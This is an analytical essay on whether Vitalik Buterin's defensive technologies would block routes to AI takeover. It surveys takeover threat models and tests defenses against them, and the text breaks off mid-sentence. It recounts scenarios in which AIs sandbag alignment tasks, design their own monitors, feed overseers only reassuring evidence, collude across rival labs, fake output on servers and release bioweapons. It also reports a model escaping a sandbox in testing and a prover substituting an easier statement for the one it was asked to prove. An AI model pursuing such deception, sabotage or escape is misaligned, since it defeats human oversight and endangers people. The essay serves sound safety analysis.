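# Which routes to AI takeover would defensive technology block?

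## What is defensive accelerationism, and what does it claim about AI takeover?

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a program to speed up technologies that favor defense over attack and do not concentrate power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed it in a November 2023 essay. It has since brought together people who work on vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for public debate. Much of the danger that concerns them comes from other people, including criminals, hostile states and careless laboratories. Buterin thinks the same technologies would also help if an AI system tried to take over the world, and he has matched particular defenses to particular ways it might try. How well they match depends partly on the definitions of "misaligned AI" and "takeover".

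A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be malicious or conscious. Mild cases are already familiar. The journalist Drew Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, contrasts a chatbot that stretches a conversation a few turns too long with a system that has access to money, networks or weapons and acts faster than people can supervise. The usual argument for worry, called instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unaltered, has more resources and becomes more capable. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reasons to resist correction and gather power. This argument concerns competent, goal-directed systems in general, and how far any particular trained model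 fits that description is an empirical question.

Takeover means that AI systems gain enough power that humans can no longer correct, stop or remove them. An AI that crashes a bank or deletes a company's records has done serious damage, but it has not taken over, because people can still shut it down and repair what it broke. A takeover need not kill anyone. Parliaments and courts could keep operating while nobody in them had any practical way to switch the systems off. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) includes both deadly and non-deadly takeovers when he writes of "doom, or irreversible human disempowerment".

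### Buterin's program

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds to a manifesto in praise of technology and markets that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. He points to a chart of life expectancy in which two world wars and the Spanish flu are dips in a century of enormous gains, and he concludes that delaying technology in general by even a decade would do great harm. But he disagrees with Andreessen about which technologies to pursue. He argues that some kinds improve the world much more reliably than others and that some can offset the harm others do, and he doesn't expect the profit motive alone to select them. He treats AI as a special case that calls for unusual caution. He also reports polls asking whether people would rather see a dangerous technology monopolized or delayed by ten years. Respondents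 chose the delay by wide margins on three platforms and for three different potential monopolists. These were informal polls on social media, so they are better evidence about his audience than about the public.

The essay divides defense into four domains:

- **Large-scale physical defense** keeps people and infrastructure safe from physical attack and disruption. Solar panels and batteries count, because a town that makes and stores its own electricity is harder to cut off.
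- **Biodefense** covers protection from disease, including filtered indoor air, early detection of outbreaks in wastewater, and vaccines that many facilities could make from open instructions.
- **Cyber-defense** includes cryptography, sandboxing (running a program in a sealed compartment) and formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification.
- **Information defense** helps people judge claims when others are trying to mislead them. Buterin's favorite examples are Community Notes, a system through which users of the social network X attach corrections to posts, and prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen.

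In the 2025 essay, he uses a story to illustrate how such tools might work together. It is 2042 and a new virus is spreading. Buildings already filter their air heavily, and people can update their pocket air testers to detect the virus within a day of scientists publishing its genetic sequence. About 60 percent of the population follows a simple protocol of putting on a mask if the tester beeps and staying home after a positive test. Together with the filters, this pushes transmission below the level at which an outbreak can sustain itself. The disease is gone two months later, although simulations suggest it could have been five times worse than Covid. The numbers are invented, but the story shows the kind of defense he wants, one that protects a city without anyone ordering people indoors.

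Buterin insists on decentralization because he thinks small, free communities can hold their own where defense is easy, whereas easy attack leads to constant fighting until somebody strong enough to stop it sets himself up as protector and stays in power. A defensive program that works by giving a central authority more power therefore risks producing the domination it was meant to prevent. He cites a hypothetical scheme in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads encrypted audio and video for machines to interpret, and objects that the central authority is often itself the source of risk. As evidence from Covid, he points to government-funded research that may have caused the pandemic, the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge airborne spread, and the political backlash against mandates. The origin of the virus remains contested, as he acknowledges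 by writing "may", so the research example is weak evidence, but his general point doesn't depend on it. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". A surveillance system powerful enough to stop every attacker would also be valuable for a misaligned AI to capture.

He also opposes giving up acceleration. He thinks a general slowdown rewards whoever cheats most plausibly, though he grants that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far. But he also thinks that acceleration without a preference for defense, even when it is decentralized, offers no way to prevent AIs from disempowering humans as a whole.

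### Buying time, and three lines about takeover

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that relying on better vaccines and software is fine if strong AI is 50 years away, but that AI of human-level generality may be three years away, and superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, another three. On that schedule, they said, somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work. In his 2025 essay, Buterin answers with two proposals, shaped by his worry that regulation tends to fit only the technology of the moment. For example, California's AI safety bill SB-1047, which he defended against some of its critics, used training costs above $100 million as a threshold. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a strong model for $6 million, by Buterin's figure.

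One proposal is legal liability, which would let people harmed by an AI sue those who used it, offered it as a service or built it. Buterin most favors liability for users, because it rewards developers for making tools that do what the user wants. He would also hold liable the owners and operators of any equipment that an AI takes over, for instance by hacking, in the course of causing a catastrophe. A data center or biology laboratory that might have to pay for such damage would have a reason to make its systems harder to break into. Buterin admits that liability does little about militaries and others who are in practice above the law.

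If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would add a hardware pause. Industrial AI chips would contain a trusted component that lets them keep running only if it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military affiliation. Withholding the signatures would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent, and he imagines doing so for one or two years at a critical moment. The signatures would not be specific to any device, so the signers could not exempt a favored company or army. The proposal is in some tension with the rest of d/acc, because three institutions would have the power to shut down most of the world's AI. Buterin answers that a limit should apply to everyone equally and that consumer devices should be excluded.

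He calls both measures "temporary stopgaps". His reason is that whatever a supercomputer can do today, a laptop will probably be able to do five years later, at which point a lock on industrial chips stops mattering. The time has to buy something more durable, and this is where he brings in d/acc. He asks how an AI would take over the world if it did, and gives three answers, each with its defense:

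- It hacks our computers. The defense is cyber-defense.
- It creates a super-plague. The defense is biodefense.
- It convinces us, either to trust it or to distrust each other. The defense is information defense.

That is nearly the whole argument as Buterin states it. Each line pairs a route, meaning a sequence of steps by which a misaligned AI could take over, with a kind of technology that is supposed to interfere with it. Buterin doesn't say how much coverage each defense gives, meaning how much it would lower the chance that the route succeeds. He also doesn't claim that the list is complete.

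Even so, the essay gives some reason to doubt that three lines are enough. None of them covers large-scale physical defense, one of the four original domains. Buterin also writes that militaries are, realistically, the actors most likely to be responsible for a superintelligence catastrophe. An AI that an army had already armed might not need to hack computers, create a virus or persuade anyone.

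D/acc was also always only part of his answer to superintelligence. In the near term he wants developers to build AI as tools rather than highly autonomous agents. Later he wants brain-computer interfaces and similar devices to link people and machines more tightly, until the superintelligence is a close combination of the two. Biodefense and secure software would have to keep the world stable in the meantime.

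### Where Buterin stands in late 2026

In his most recent long statement, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, published on 28 November 2026, Mowshowitz disagrees with the blogger Scott Alexander, who had written against a position he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". By Mowshowitz's account, SURA holds that companies and countries worried about AI should stop developing it whether or not their rivals do, and that worried employees should quit. Alexander would prefer a negotiated global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it will probably fail, and he fears that unilateral stopping would wreck the fallback, Plan C.

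In Plan C, as Buterin (2026) summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, AI companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead. At the edge of dangerous superintelligence, they pause among themselves, work on making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Buterin objects that this is functionally the same as the openly nationalist plan, in which our side must win because our side is good. He argues against Alexander by quoting Alexander's older writing on asymmetric weapons, which work better in the hands of people who are right. Logical debate is supposed to be such a weapon, while violence works for anyone who uses it. The technologies d/acc favors are similarly asymmetric, since a vaccine or a proof that a program is correct is far more useful for protecting people than for attacking them. A lead in building superintelligence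 has no such property. Buterin rates his confidence in the whole essay as medium.

According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), a short news summary, he argues that Plan C relies on several uncertain premises, including that a powerful system can be aligned at all and that the front-runner can keep control of it under pressure. His alternative is to distribute defensive AI tools so widely that no organization holds a decisive advantage. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) among several jurisdictions so that no single organization controls all of them. This last idea differs in kind from the three lines of 2025 because it limits who can run or remove the AI, while measures such as hardened software and clean air protect the targets of an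 attack.

Buterin still sounds hopeful about cyber-defense, provided there is time. In October 2026 he backed the Chinese company Moonshot AI's decision to leave high-end offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports his argument that limiting what a model can do is much less harmful than limiting who may use it, and that the world needs as long as possible to harden its systems, review old code and formally verify new code before the most powerful attacks arrive. iProUP also reports that he said in September he was betting close to 90 percent of his net worth on AI not destroying the security of cryptocurrency. The bet is sincere, but it covers only cryptocurrency, whose developers have unusually strong reasons to secure their code. A typical hospital or water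 company has far more old software and far less money to fix it.

### One set of defenses for people and machines

The three lines rest on an assumption that Buterin states only in passing, when he remarks that formal verification and secure hardware protect Ethereum wallets and also make society less vulnerable to cyberattacks, potentially including those by a superintelligent AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for it more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), though their forecast is nearly the opposite of his. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, roughly as electricity did, and regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk.

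Narayanan and Kapoor begin with misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the difference lies in how the email is used. So the main defenses belong outside the model, where an attack would land, and include email filters, patched software and well-protected infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that these defenses also protect against a misaligned AI. They prefer this approach to restricting capable models to a few actors, partly because restriction concentrates power and creates single points of failure, an objection close to Buterin's.

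In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam (2026) similarly argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI and that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access to capable models. His argument supports the decentralization part of d/acc. Whether defenses that many people have built with AI would hold against a misaligned system is a separate question.

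Part of the reasoning about downstream defenses is plainly right. A patch to a hospital's software closes the hole to criminal gangs and AIs alike, and an air filter removes a virus whether a person or an AI designed it. But extending the argument from human attackers to AI ones requires at least two further premises. One is that the AI isn't capable enough to defeat defenses that stop human attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor can assume this fairly easily because they expect gradual progress. It is harder for Buterin to assume, since he is writing for a world in which superintelligence may be five years off. His best reply is probably formal verification, because a correct proof holds however clever the attacker is, at least for the properties included in the specification.

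A defense also only helps if the AI has to get past it. Human criminals mostly start outside the systems they attack, so defenders have designed their tools to keep outsiders out. But an AI that a company has deployed to write its code or run its laboratory already has a login to the company's systems.

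## By what routes could a misaligned AI take power, and how can a defense be tested against them?

Buterin gives each of his three routes a single line. Other writers have written longer lists, usually to answer skeptics who ask how a computer program could take over the world. They wanted to make the danger concrete and mostly didn't discuss defenses, so their lists need some rearranging before anyone can check a defense against them.

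### Three lists

80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice on global problems, describes seven techniques that a power-seeking AI could use. It could hack computers, acquire money, persuade or coerce particular people, gain broader social influence (for example, by lobbying or meddling in elections), develop new technology, improve its own capabilities, or acquire the means to destroy things people need. Human hackers have already stolen $624 million from the cryptocurrency network Ronin, and nobody noticed for six days. In 2010 the Stuxnet virus destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges that had no connection to the internet. 80,000 Hours doesn't rank the techniques and notes that they could all interact. For example, an AI might hack an exchange to get money and then spend it on drones.

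Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, covers much of the same ground. It first discusses what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers": AI research, hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning and developing weapons. Karnofsky then argues that AIs might not need any of these if there were enough copies. Suppose that training the first AI able to do any remote worker's job takes 10^30 computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a combined 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a forecasting report, and they are rough, so the exact number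 of copies means little. The argument mainly depends on training taking vastly more computation than running a copy.

Such a population would still run on servers that people can unplug. The AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario therefore need property where nobody can shut them down, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might recruit human allies to rent servers and buy land. They might exploit security holes in a company's data center and fake their output, so that managers see hundreds of thousands of diligent workers while the machines do something else. If armies had already put AIs in charge of drones, the AIs could defend territory or bargain with a government for protection. From such a headquarters, they could make more money, develop weapons and build robots.

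Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, instead reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Of these, four ended in human extinction, two involved engineered pandemics, two involved the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each involved war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. They sorted the scenarios by outcome because most had several mechanisms, often with one triggering the next, that they couldn't separate consistently. Any list of routes faces the same difficulty. Their method also favors conspicuous disasters. They excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, and it is hard to estimate the economic damage from people gradually losing influence over AIs that keep the economy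 running.

### How the race ending of *AI 2027* unfolds

The most detailed account is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which slows down in one ending and keeps racing a Chinese rival in the other.

The race ending depends on a decision in October 2027 about Agent-4, an OpenBrain model that does most of the company's research and also runs its cybersecurity. Researchers have found that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been spending effort on doing them badly. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting the topics of deception and takeover. But the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese company is two months behind, so a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

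Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 designs much of the system that is supposed to monitor it. It works out from the company's internal messages what would alarm or reassure the committee, and makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. By December it is advising members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders. It persuades them by fairly mundane means, giving excellent advice, trading favors and pushing gently. AI 2027 says that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

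In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, and a misaligned Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about the US. Both governments set up special economic zones where AIs plan production and ordinary regulations don't apply. Well-paid human workers build the factories, taking instructions from Agent-5 through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones turn out a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The governments accept, but the treaty is really a bargain between the AIs. In mid-2030, when the robot economy needs the land where people live, the successor releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities. It later triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors.

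Buterin's three lines of defense fit this sequence poorly. AI 2027 says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. On that account, the takeover had in effect happened about two and a half years before anyone fell ill. Filtered air in 2030 might save lives, but people would already have lost control. Hardening software against break-ins does little either, because Agent-5 never has to break into OpenBrain. Information defense would at least act early enough, but it would need to protect a few dozen officials who are getting good advice from a source they trust, and Community Notes was designed for strangers arguing in public.

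This is one story by people who take the danger very seriously. They say they aren't particularly attached to it and explored many other branches. It helps show how routes can fit together, but it isn't evidence of how often they would.

### Six routes and a shared step

Sorting these accounts by what the AI actually uses to gain power, and by what sort of defense might interfere, gives six routes.

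| Route | 80,000 Hours | Cold Takes | *AI 2027*, race ending | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber seizure: breaking into computers and controlling what depends on them | Hacking | Infiltrating systems worldwide | Minor; Agent-5 offers cyberattacks on China | Cybersecurity incident, infrastructure disruption |
| Pathogens: making and releasing a disease | Part of destructive capacity | One of the weapons a headquarters could develop | The final attack | Engineered pandemics |
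| Persuasion: changing what publics or officials believe | Persuasion, social influence | Manipulation of allies and leaders | Lobbying of officials | Human manipulation |
| Accumulation of resources: gathering money, computing power and influence | Money, scaling up capabilities | Trading, buying servers and property | Special economic zones | Economic disruption (a loose match) |
| Robots and military systems: gaining physical force | Control of autonomous weapons | Drones, robots with back doors | Robot factories and drones | War |
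| Positions inside institutions: using access and authority that people have granted | No heading of its own | Fakery on company servers, AIs in high-level decisions | The first step, and the basis of the rest | No category |

The accounts agree most on hacking, pathogens and persuasion, the same three that Buterin picked, and nearly as well on money and weapons, which he left out. 80,000 Hours touches on the last row when discussing an AI that deceives the people able to shut it down, but gives it no heading. Everything in *AI 2027*, however, depends on it. O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues, in *Paths to failure* (2023), call a version of it "takeover from within", in which the leaders of a company or a state rely more and more on their AI's decisions until they are figureheads.

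Positions and persuasion overlap, since an AI can persuade people to give it a better position. It still makes sense to separate them, because an AI with permission to change a company's code can misuse that permission without changing anyone's beliefs, and a tool that helps people judge claims would not prevent that.

The table has no separate rows for two of the techniques from 80,000 Hours, new technology and self-improvement. A new technology belongs in the row for what it can do, so a new virus goes with pathogens and a new drone with military systems. Self-improvement mostly makes the other routes more likely to work, and an AI that had improved itself would still have to use one of them to gain power.

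Hiring human helpers also has no row, even though helpers appear in nearly every account. In Karnofsky's, the AI's human allies rent the servers and sign for the property. An AI with a design for a virus but no laboratory needs somebody to do the bench work, and one that makes money legally may need a person to open the account or serve as a company director. Even Agent-5 employs people to build its factories. Most of these helpers could do their jobs without believing anything unusual about their employer. But hiring even a thousand of them doesn't give an AI control of anything unless it uses their labor to get it. Recruitment is therefore a step shared by several routes, and a defense that makes it harder could lower the chances of all of them at once.

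Money and computing power are also shared steps, but they have their own row because at a large enough scale they are a form of power in themselves. An AI that owned most of the world's data centers would be very hard to remove, even if it never attacked anyone.

### Testing a defense against a chain of steps

Stix and colleagues describe the harm in a loss-of-control scenario as a row of falling dominoes that people might interrupt partway along. A route to takeover has the same shape, and a little arithmetic makes it possible to compare defenses. If a route has n steps, and the AI must complete all of them, the chance that the route succeeds is

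P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here each p is the chance that a step succeeds, given that all the earlier steps have.

In a simple pathogen route with invented numbers, the AI has a 0.8 chance of obtaining a workable design, a 0.5 chance of finding someone to make it, and a 0.5 chance of spreading it past the point of containment. Multiplying these gives the route a 0.2 chance of success. If cleaner indoor air halves the last figure to 0.25, the route's chance drops to 0.1. Halving the middle figure instead, perhaps by checking who orders synthetic DNA, also gives 0.1, and doing both gives 0.05. Because proportional cuts multiply wherever they fall in the chain, a weak defense at each of several steps can match a strong one at a single step, provided the AI can't get around them all with the same method.

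Choosing the steps is harder. The example stops when the disease is out of control, but a pandemic isn't a takeover. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours article points out that an AI, unlike people, needs electricity to survive. If it kills or disables the workers who run power stations, it has to replace them or lose its electricity. Replacing them is another step, and possibly a difficult one. In *AI 2027*, the robots come before the virus, so the AI has already taken that step.

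Dividing a route into many steps can also make it look less likely than it is. Ten steps at 0.8 each give only about 0.11, so almost any route looks unlikely if it is divided finely enough. The estimate for each step should therefore assume that the earlier steps succeeded. An AI that has just deceived its developers and obtained a laboratory is evidently capable, so its remaining steps should get higher probabilities. It may also have several ways to complete a step, as Karnofsky's copies do when they look for safe servers. A defense that blocks only one of them lowers the chance of the step by less than it first appears.

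An AI that can fail quietly and try again is also more likely to succeed. If each independent try has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five tries is about 67 percent. Halving the chance per try to 10 percent lowers this only to about 41 percent. A defense that exposes the first failure, so that people find the AI and shut it down, can hold it to one try. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the probabilities for a real takeover route.

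To test a defense against a route, one should first ask which step of the route it acts on. Clean air, for example, affects how a disease spreads but not how it is designed. If nobody can point to a step, the defense doesn't cover that route, however useful it may be otherwise.

It also matters whether the defense blocks the step, slows it or exposes it. Formal verification can block a step that depends on a particular kind of software flaw. Slowing an AI down helps only if people use the extra time, and exposing it helps only if somebody responds. In *AI 2027*, the noise experiments and the probes expose Agent-4, but six committee members still vote to carry on.

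A defense also has to be in place in time. In the same scenario, the warning signs appear about three months before the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control. Nobody could refit the ventilation of a country's buildings in three months, so on that schedule only defenses already installed would help. Buterin's case for buying time addresses this problem, since a slower schedule would make many more defenses relevant.

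Finally, could the AI have tampered with the defense? Agent-5's monitors failed partly because Agent-5 had designed much of the monitoring system. Tampering is less of a worry for a mechanical air filter than for security software that an AI recently wrote.

### The route nobody has listed

Vitalik Buterin (2025) criticized *AI 2027* in *My response to AI 2027*, and the AI safety researcher Abram Demski replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. By Demski's account, Buterin grants most of the timeline for the sake of argument, examines hacking, biotechnology and persuasion as the AI's tools, and concludes that an AI victory is "far from a slam dunk". Demski thinks this approach is flawed from the start, because the method a misaligned superintelligence would choose is "probably better than any specific plan we can come up with".

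People who list possible takeover routes largely concede that they can't foresee them all. 80,000 Hours says that systems more intelligent than humans could develop plans nobody has thought of, and compares the problem to asking someone in 1945 how nuclear weapons would endanger the world decades later. *AI 2027* likens guessing Agent-4's strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player, and a person can be fairly sure of losing to such a player without being able to predict any of the moves.

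*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies every way AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all people by who, if anyone, intended the killing: nobody, a state, another institution, individuals or the AI itself. These five categories cover every case because they leave out the means of killing. In one of the paper's stories, a robotics company releases lethal pathogens in a war with governments. If an AI had released the same pathogens on its own account, the event would fall into a different category, although the same masks and filters would help in both cases. A defender needs to know the possible means of attack, and no one can prove that a list of those is complete.

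So the chain-of-steps test can show that a set of defenses is insufficient but not that it is sufficient, since blocking all six routes would still leave the unlisted ones. The test is still useful for judging Buterin's three lines, because an AI doesn't need to find a new route if a well-known one stays open.

The test also has some bearing on routes that nobody has imagined. However capable it was, a superintelligence would probably need computing power and some way of acting on the physical world, through machines or people. Defenses at the shared steps could therefore make even an unknown plan harder. Any estimate of how much harder would be a guess, because a sufficiently clever plan might need very little, and an AI that runs a company's research department would start with plenty of resources.

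Demski has a second argument, which better lists wouldn't answer. Buterin's reply relies on defensive technology, but in the *AI 2027* scenario AIs would be developing that technology, and the best of them would be allied with one another. They could fail to produce a defense that stood in their way, or produce a poor version of it. Demski thinks Buterin's picture needs a world with many more independent AI developers, and he doubts that even hundreds of companies would be enough if they all trained their systems with similar methods on similar data. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a more crowded race, in which two rivals trail OpenBrain by only a month. But rivalry among companies protects people only if the companies' AIs don't cooperate against humans. Karnofsky makes the same point about any balance of power among AIs, and in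 *AI 2027* the American and Chinese systems reach a deal with little difficulty.

Both of Demski's arguments are strongest for an AI far more capable than any person. They are weaker for the hundreds of millions of roughly human-level AI workers in Karnofsky's post. Those workers would be formidable because of their numbers, but they would mostly have to rely on methods that people already understand, such as renting servers, finding software vulnerabilities and paying people to sign leases.

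## Would hardened software keep a misaligned AI out of critical infrastructure?

Hacking and cyber-defense are the closest fit among Buterin's three pairings, because the defense directly counters what the attacker has to do. Hardening is anything done before an attack to make software and hardware more difficult to break into. It could probably keep even a very capable AI out of a system whose owners had rebuilt it for security and proved the important parts correct. But very little infrastructure has been rebuilt this way, and the 2026 tests suggest that AI attackers are improving faster than most utilities can rebuild their systems.

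An outside attacker has to complete roughly four steps to seize infrastructure. First, it gets into one of the target's computers, perhaps an office laptop. Second, it moves through the organization's network, collecting permissions as it goes. Third, it reaches the systems that open valves, trip circuit breakers or approve payments, which careful companies keep separate from their office machines. Fourth, it has to keep control of those systems while the staff try to remove it.

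To take over, an AI would have to keep control of the infrastructure it hacked. After hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews restored it within hours, largely by operating substations manually. An AI would also have to stop such crews or convince them that nothing was wrong. A saboteur does not need lasting control, so hacking is more dangerous as a way to cause a blackout than as a way to govern a country. A misaligned AI might still use a blackout as a threat or a distraction while it pursued another route.

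### What each defense does

Many break-ins depend on memory errors. In an example from Metz's *Cyber Defence*, an application writes too much into memory and the excess corrupts other data. Memory-safe languages such as Rust automatically prevent most such errors. These languages mainly hinder the first step, but they also hinder the second to some extent, because an attacker often needs a new flaw for each new machine. They don't help when a program correctly carries out a bad design, such as one that lets any employee change the pressure in a boiler.

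Sandboxing is meant to limit what an intruder can reach after getting in. A web browser runs a page's code in a compartment with few permissions, so that a flaw there doesn't expose the whole computer. Dividing a company's network into separate zones applies the same idea on a larger scale. But these barriers are also software, and they can have flaws of their own. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that in testing, GPT-6 Astra, the model it released that September, escaped a browser's sandbox and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the top level on its scale of cybersecurity danger, partly because of these results.

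Formal verification can remove flaws from the software that protects critical infrastructure. A proof shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. A developer writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a fairly small program checks each line, so nobody has to take the developer's word that the proof is correct.

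*My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes lean-zip, a file compression library. Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, built it between February and April 2026, which is fast for a verified library. Morrison used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which worked through about 660 sessions and contributed about 653 accepted changes. The library's main theorem is that compressing data with lean-zip and then decompressing the result returns the original data, for any data and compression level, within a limit on output size. On its own, this theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker would send a file made some other way. Someone has to specify and prove separately what the library does with such a file.

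Automated bug-finding and patching is cheaper and works on code that already exists. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source software for flaws the organizers planted and tried to repair them without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

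AI companies have since spent far more. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also launched Project Glasswing, an effort to secure the world's most critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the effort at more than $100 million. Google (2026) told a congressional committee that its tool CodeMender had shown "immense potential" to find and fix vulnerabilities, though this is Google's judgment of its own product.

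Reviewing and repairing flaws may now be harder than finding them. The Ethereum Foundation says that AI models increasingly identify vulnerabilities in live software faster than people can review them (The Block, *Ethereum Foundation doubles protocol security team*, 2026). A reported flaw stays open until someone repairs it, and an attacker's model may well find it too.

### Buterin's case that defenders win in the end

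In his reply to *AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin accepts that if only attackers had a superintelligent bug-finder, they would find plenty of holes. But he thinks that if everyone had such tools, developers would run them on every change to a program before releasing it, and an attacker using the same tool would find no holes left.

A little arithmetic shows why the argument needs developers to find very nearly everything. Suppose a program starts with 100 serious flaws, the developer misses each one with probability 0.01, and the attacker finds each missed flaw with probability 0.5. If the flaws are independent, the attacker's chance of finding at least one is

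1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

A developer who catches 99 percent of the flaws therefore still loses about 40 percent of the time. Catching 99.9 percent cuts that to about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, and the 0.5 chance that the attacker finds a missed flaw is too pessimistic when both sides use the same tool, because they will probably miss the same flaws. It may be too optimistic when the attacker is a much stronger AI. So Buterin's argument works well for criminals using public models, but less well for a misaligned superintelligence, which is the threat he is addressing. He partly concedes this when he writes that defense is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

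His evidence is fairly weak. It is mainly a trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. The trend assumes top-quality security techniques, so it is some evidence about the best-made software but little about the software a water company uses. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most very smart people in cybersecurity.

*AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking thousands of times faster than people. Buterin also argues that if these copies couldn't write code without exploitable flaws, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario supposes. This is a good reason to think that secure code is possible in such a world. But utilities might not be running that code by then, and the copies might not want to write it for them.

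Formal verification offers a way around this difficulty. Buterin made it the center of his case in September 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. He argued that an AI able to prove results like that one could also prove that even a very complicated program is secure, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*.

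The comparison leaves out the work of fixing the software first. Most programs in use contain flaws, and no AI can prove a flawed program correct until somebody repairs or rewrites it. Metz also reports that training AI to verify code is considerably harder than training it on mathematics, because software is messier. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor whose startup &Truth sells verification, is more hopeful. Experts can take years to verify a program by hand, and his company is one of several that hope to do it in hours or days.

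### What a proof leaves out

Before anyone can prove a program secure, they have to define "secure". Buterin points out that this can mean protection against forged messages, leaked keys, compromised servers and more, and that a definition can run past a thousand lines and still omit something important. According to the Turkish report *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt*, he also thinks the definition for a user interface may become as long as the code itself, while messaging protocols, sandboxes and cryptography are better suited to proof. Industrial control probably has some requirements that are easy to define and some that are hard. "Never let the pressure exceed this limit" is short and checkable, but "obey only legitimate instructions" is much harder to write down because it depends on facts about people that aren't available to the software.

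Verified programs have contained bugs. Buterin (2026) collects several examples in *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*. CompCert is a verified compiler, a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions. Its proof assumed that a later tool would catch numbers too large for one kind of instruction, but researchers found in 2011 that this assumption could fail. In November 2025, an engineer reported that a partly verified cryptography library produced different keys on different machines from the same input, because of a fault in a part whose proof was unfinished. Buterin attributes some of the bugs to developers verifying only part of the code, and others to their forgetting to state a property that mattered.

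He also mentions a smaller mishap that matters more for takeover. He once asked an AI model called Leanstral to prove a statement, and it substituted a different one that was easier to prove. The checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. This bears on Abram Demski's objection that AIs might sabotage the defenses people ask them to build. Proof-checking greatly reduces the opportunity for sabotage, because a misaligned AI can't get a flaw past a sound checker if the specification excludes it. But the AI can still propose a specification with a gap, which people would have to notice themselves. A team that let an AI write the specification as well as the program and the proof would therefore get much less protection than it expected.

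Buterin proposes making the trusted part of software small. He expects software to divide into a secure core, which developers verify as thoroughly as they can, and less reliable outer parts that run in sandboxes with minimal permissions. The cores would include operating-system kernels, Ethereum, some hardware and the systems that run connected devices. By September he was saying that developers should verify whole programs, since a bug in a part they had thought harmless could bring down the rest. Either approach would cover the first three steps well wherever someone had built it.

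### The mathematics underneath

Proofs about secure communication also rest on assumptions about mathematics. One team has used Lean to study the way the messaging app Signal sets up its encryption keys. Roughly, the theorem Buterin quotes states that

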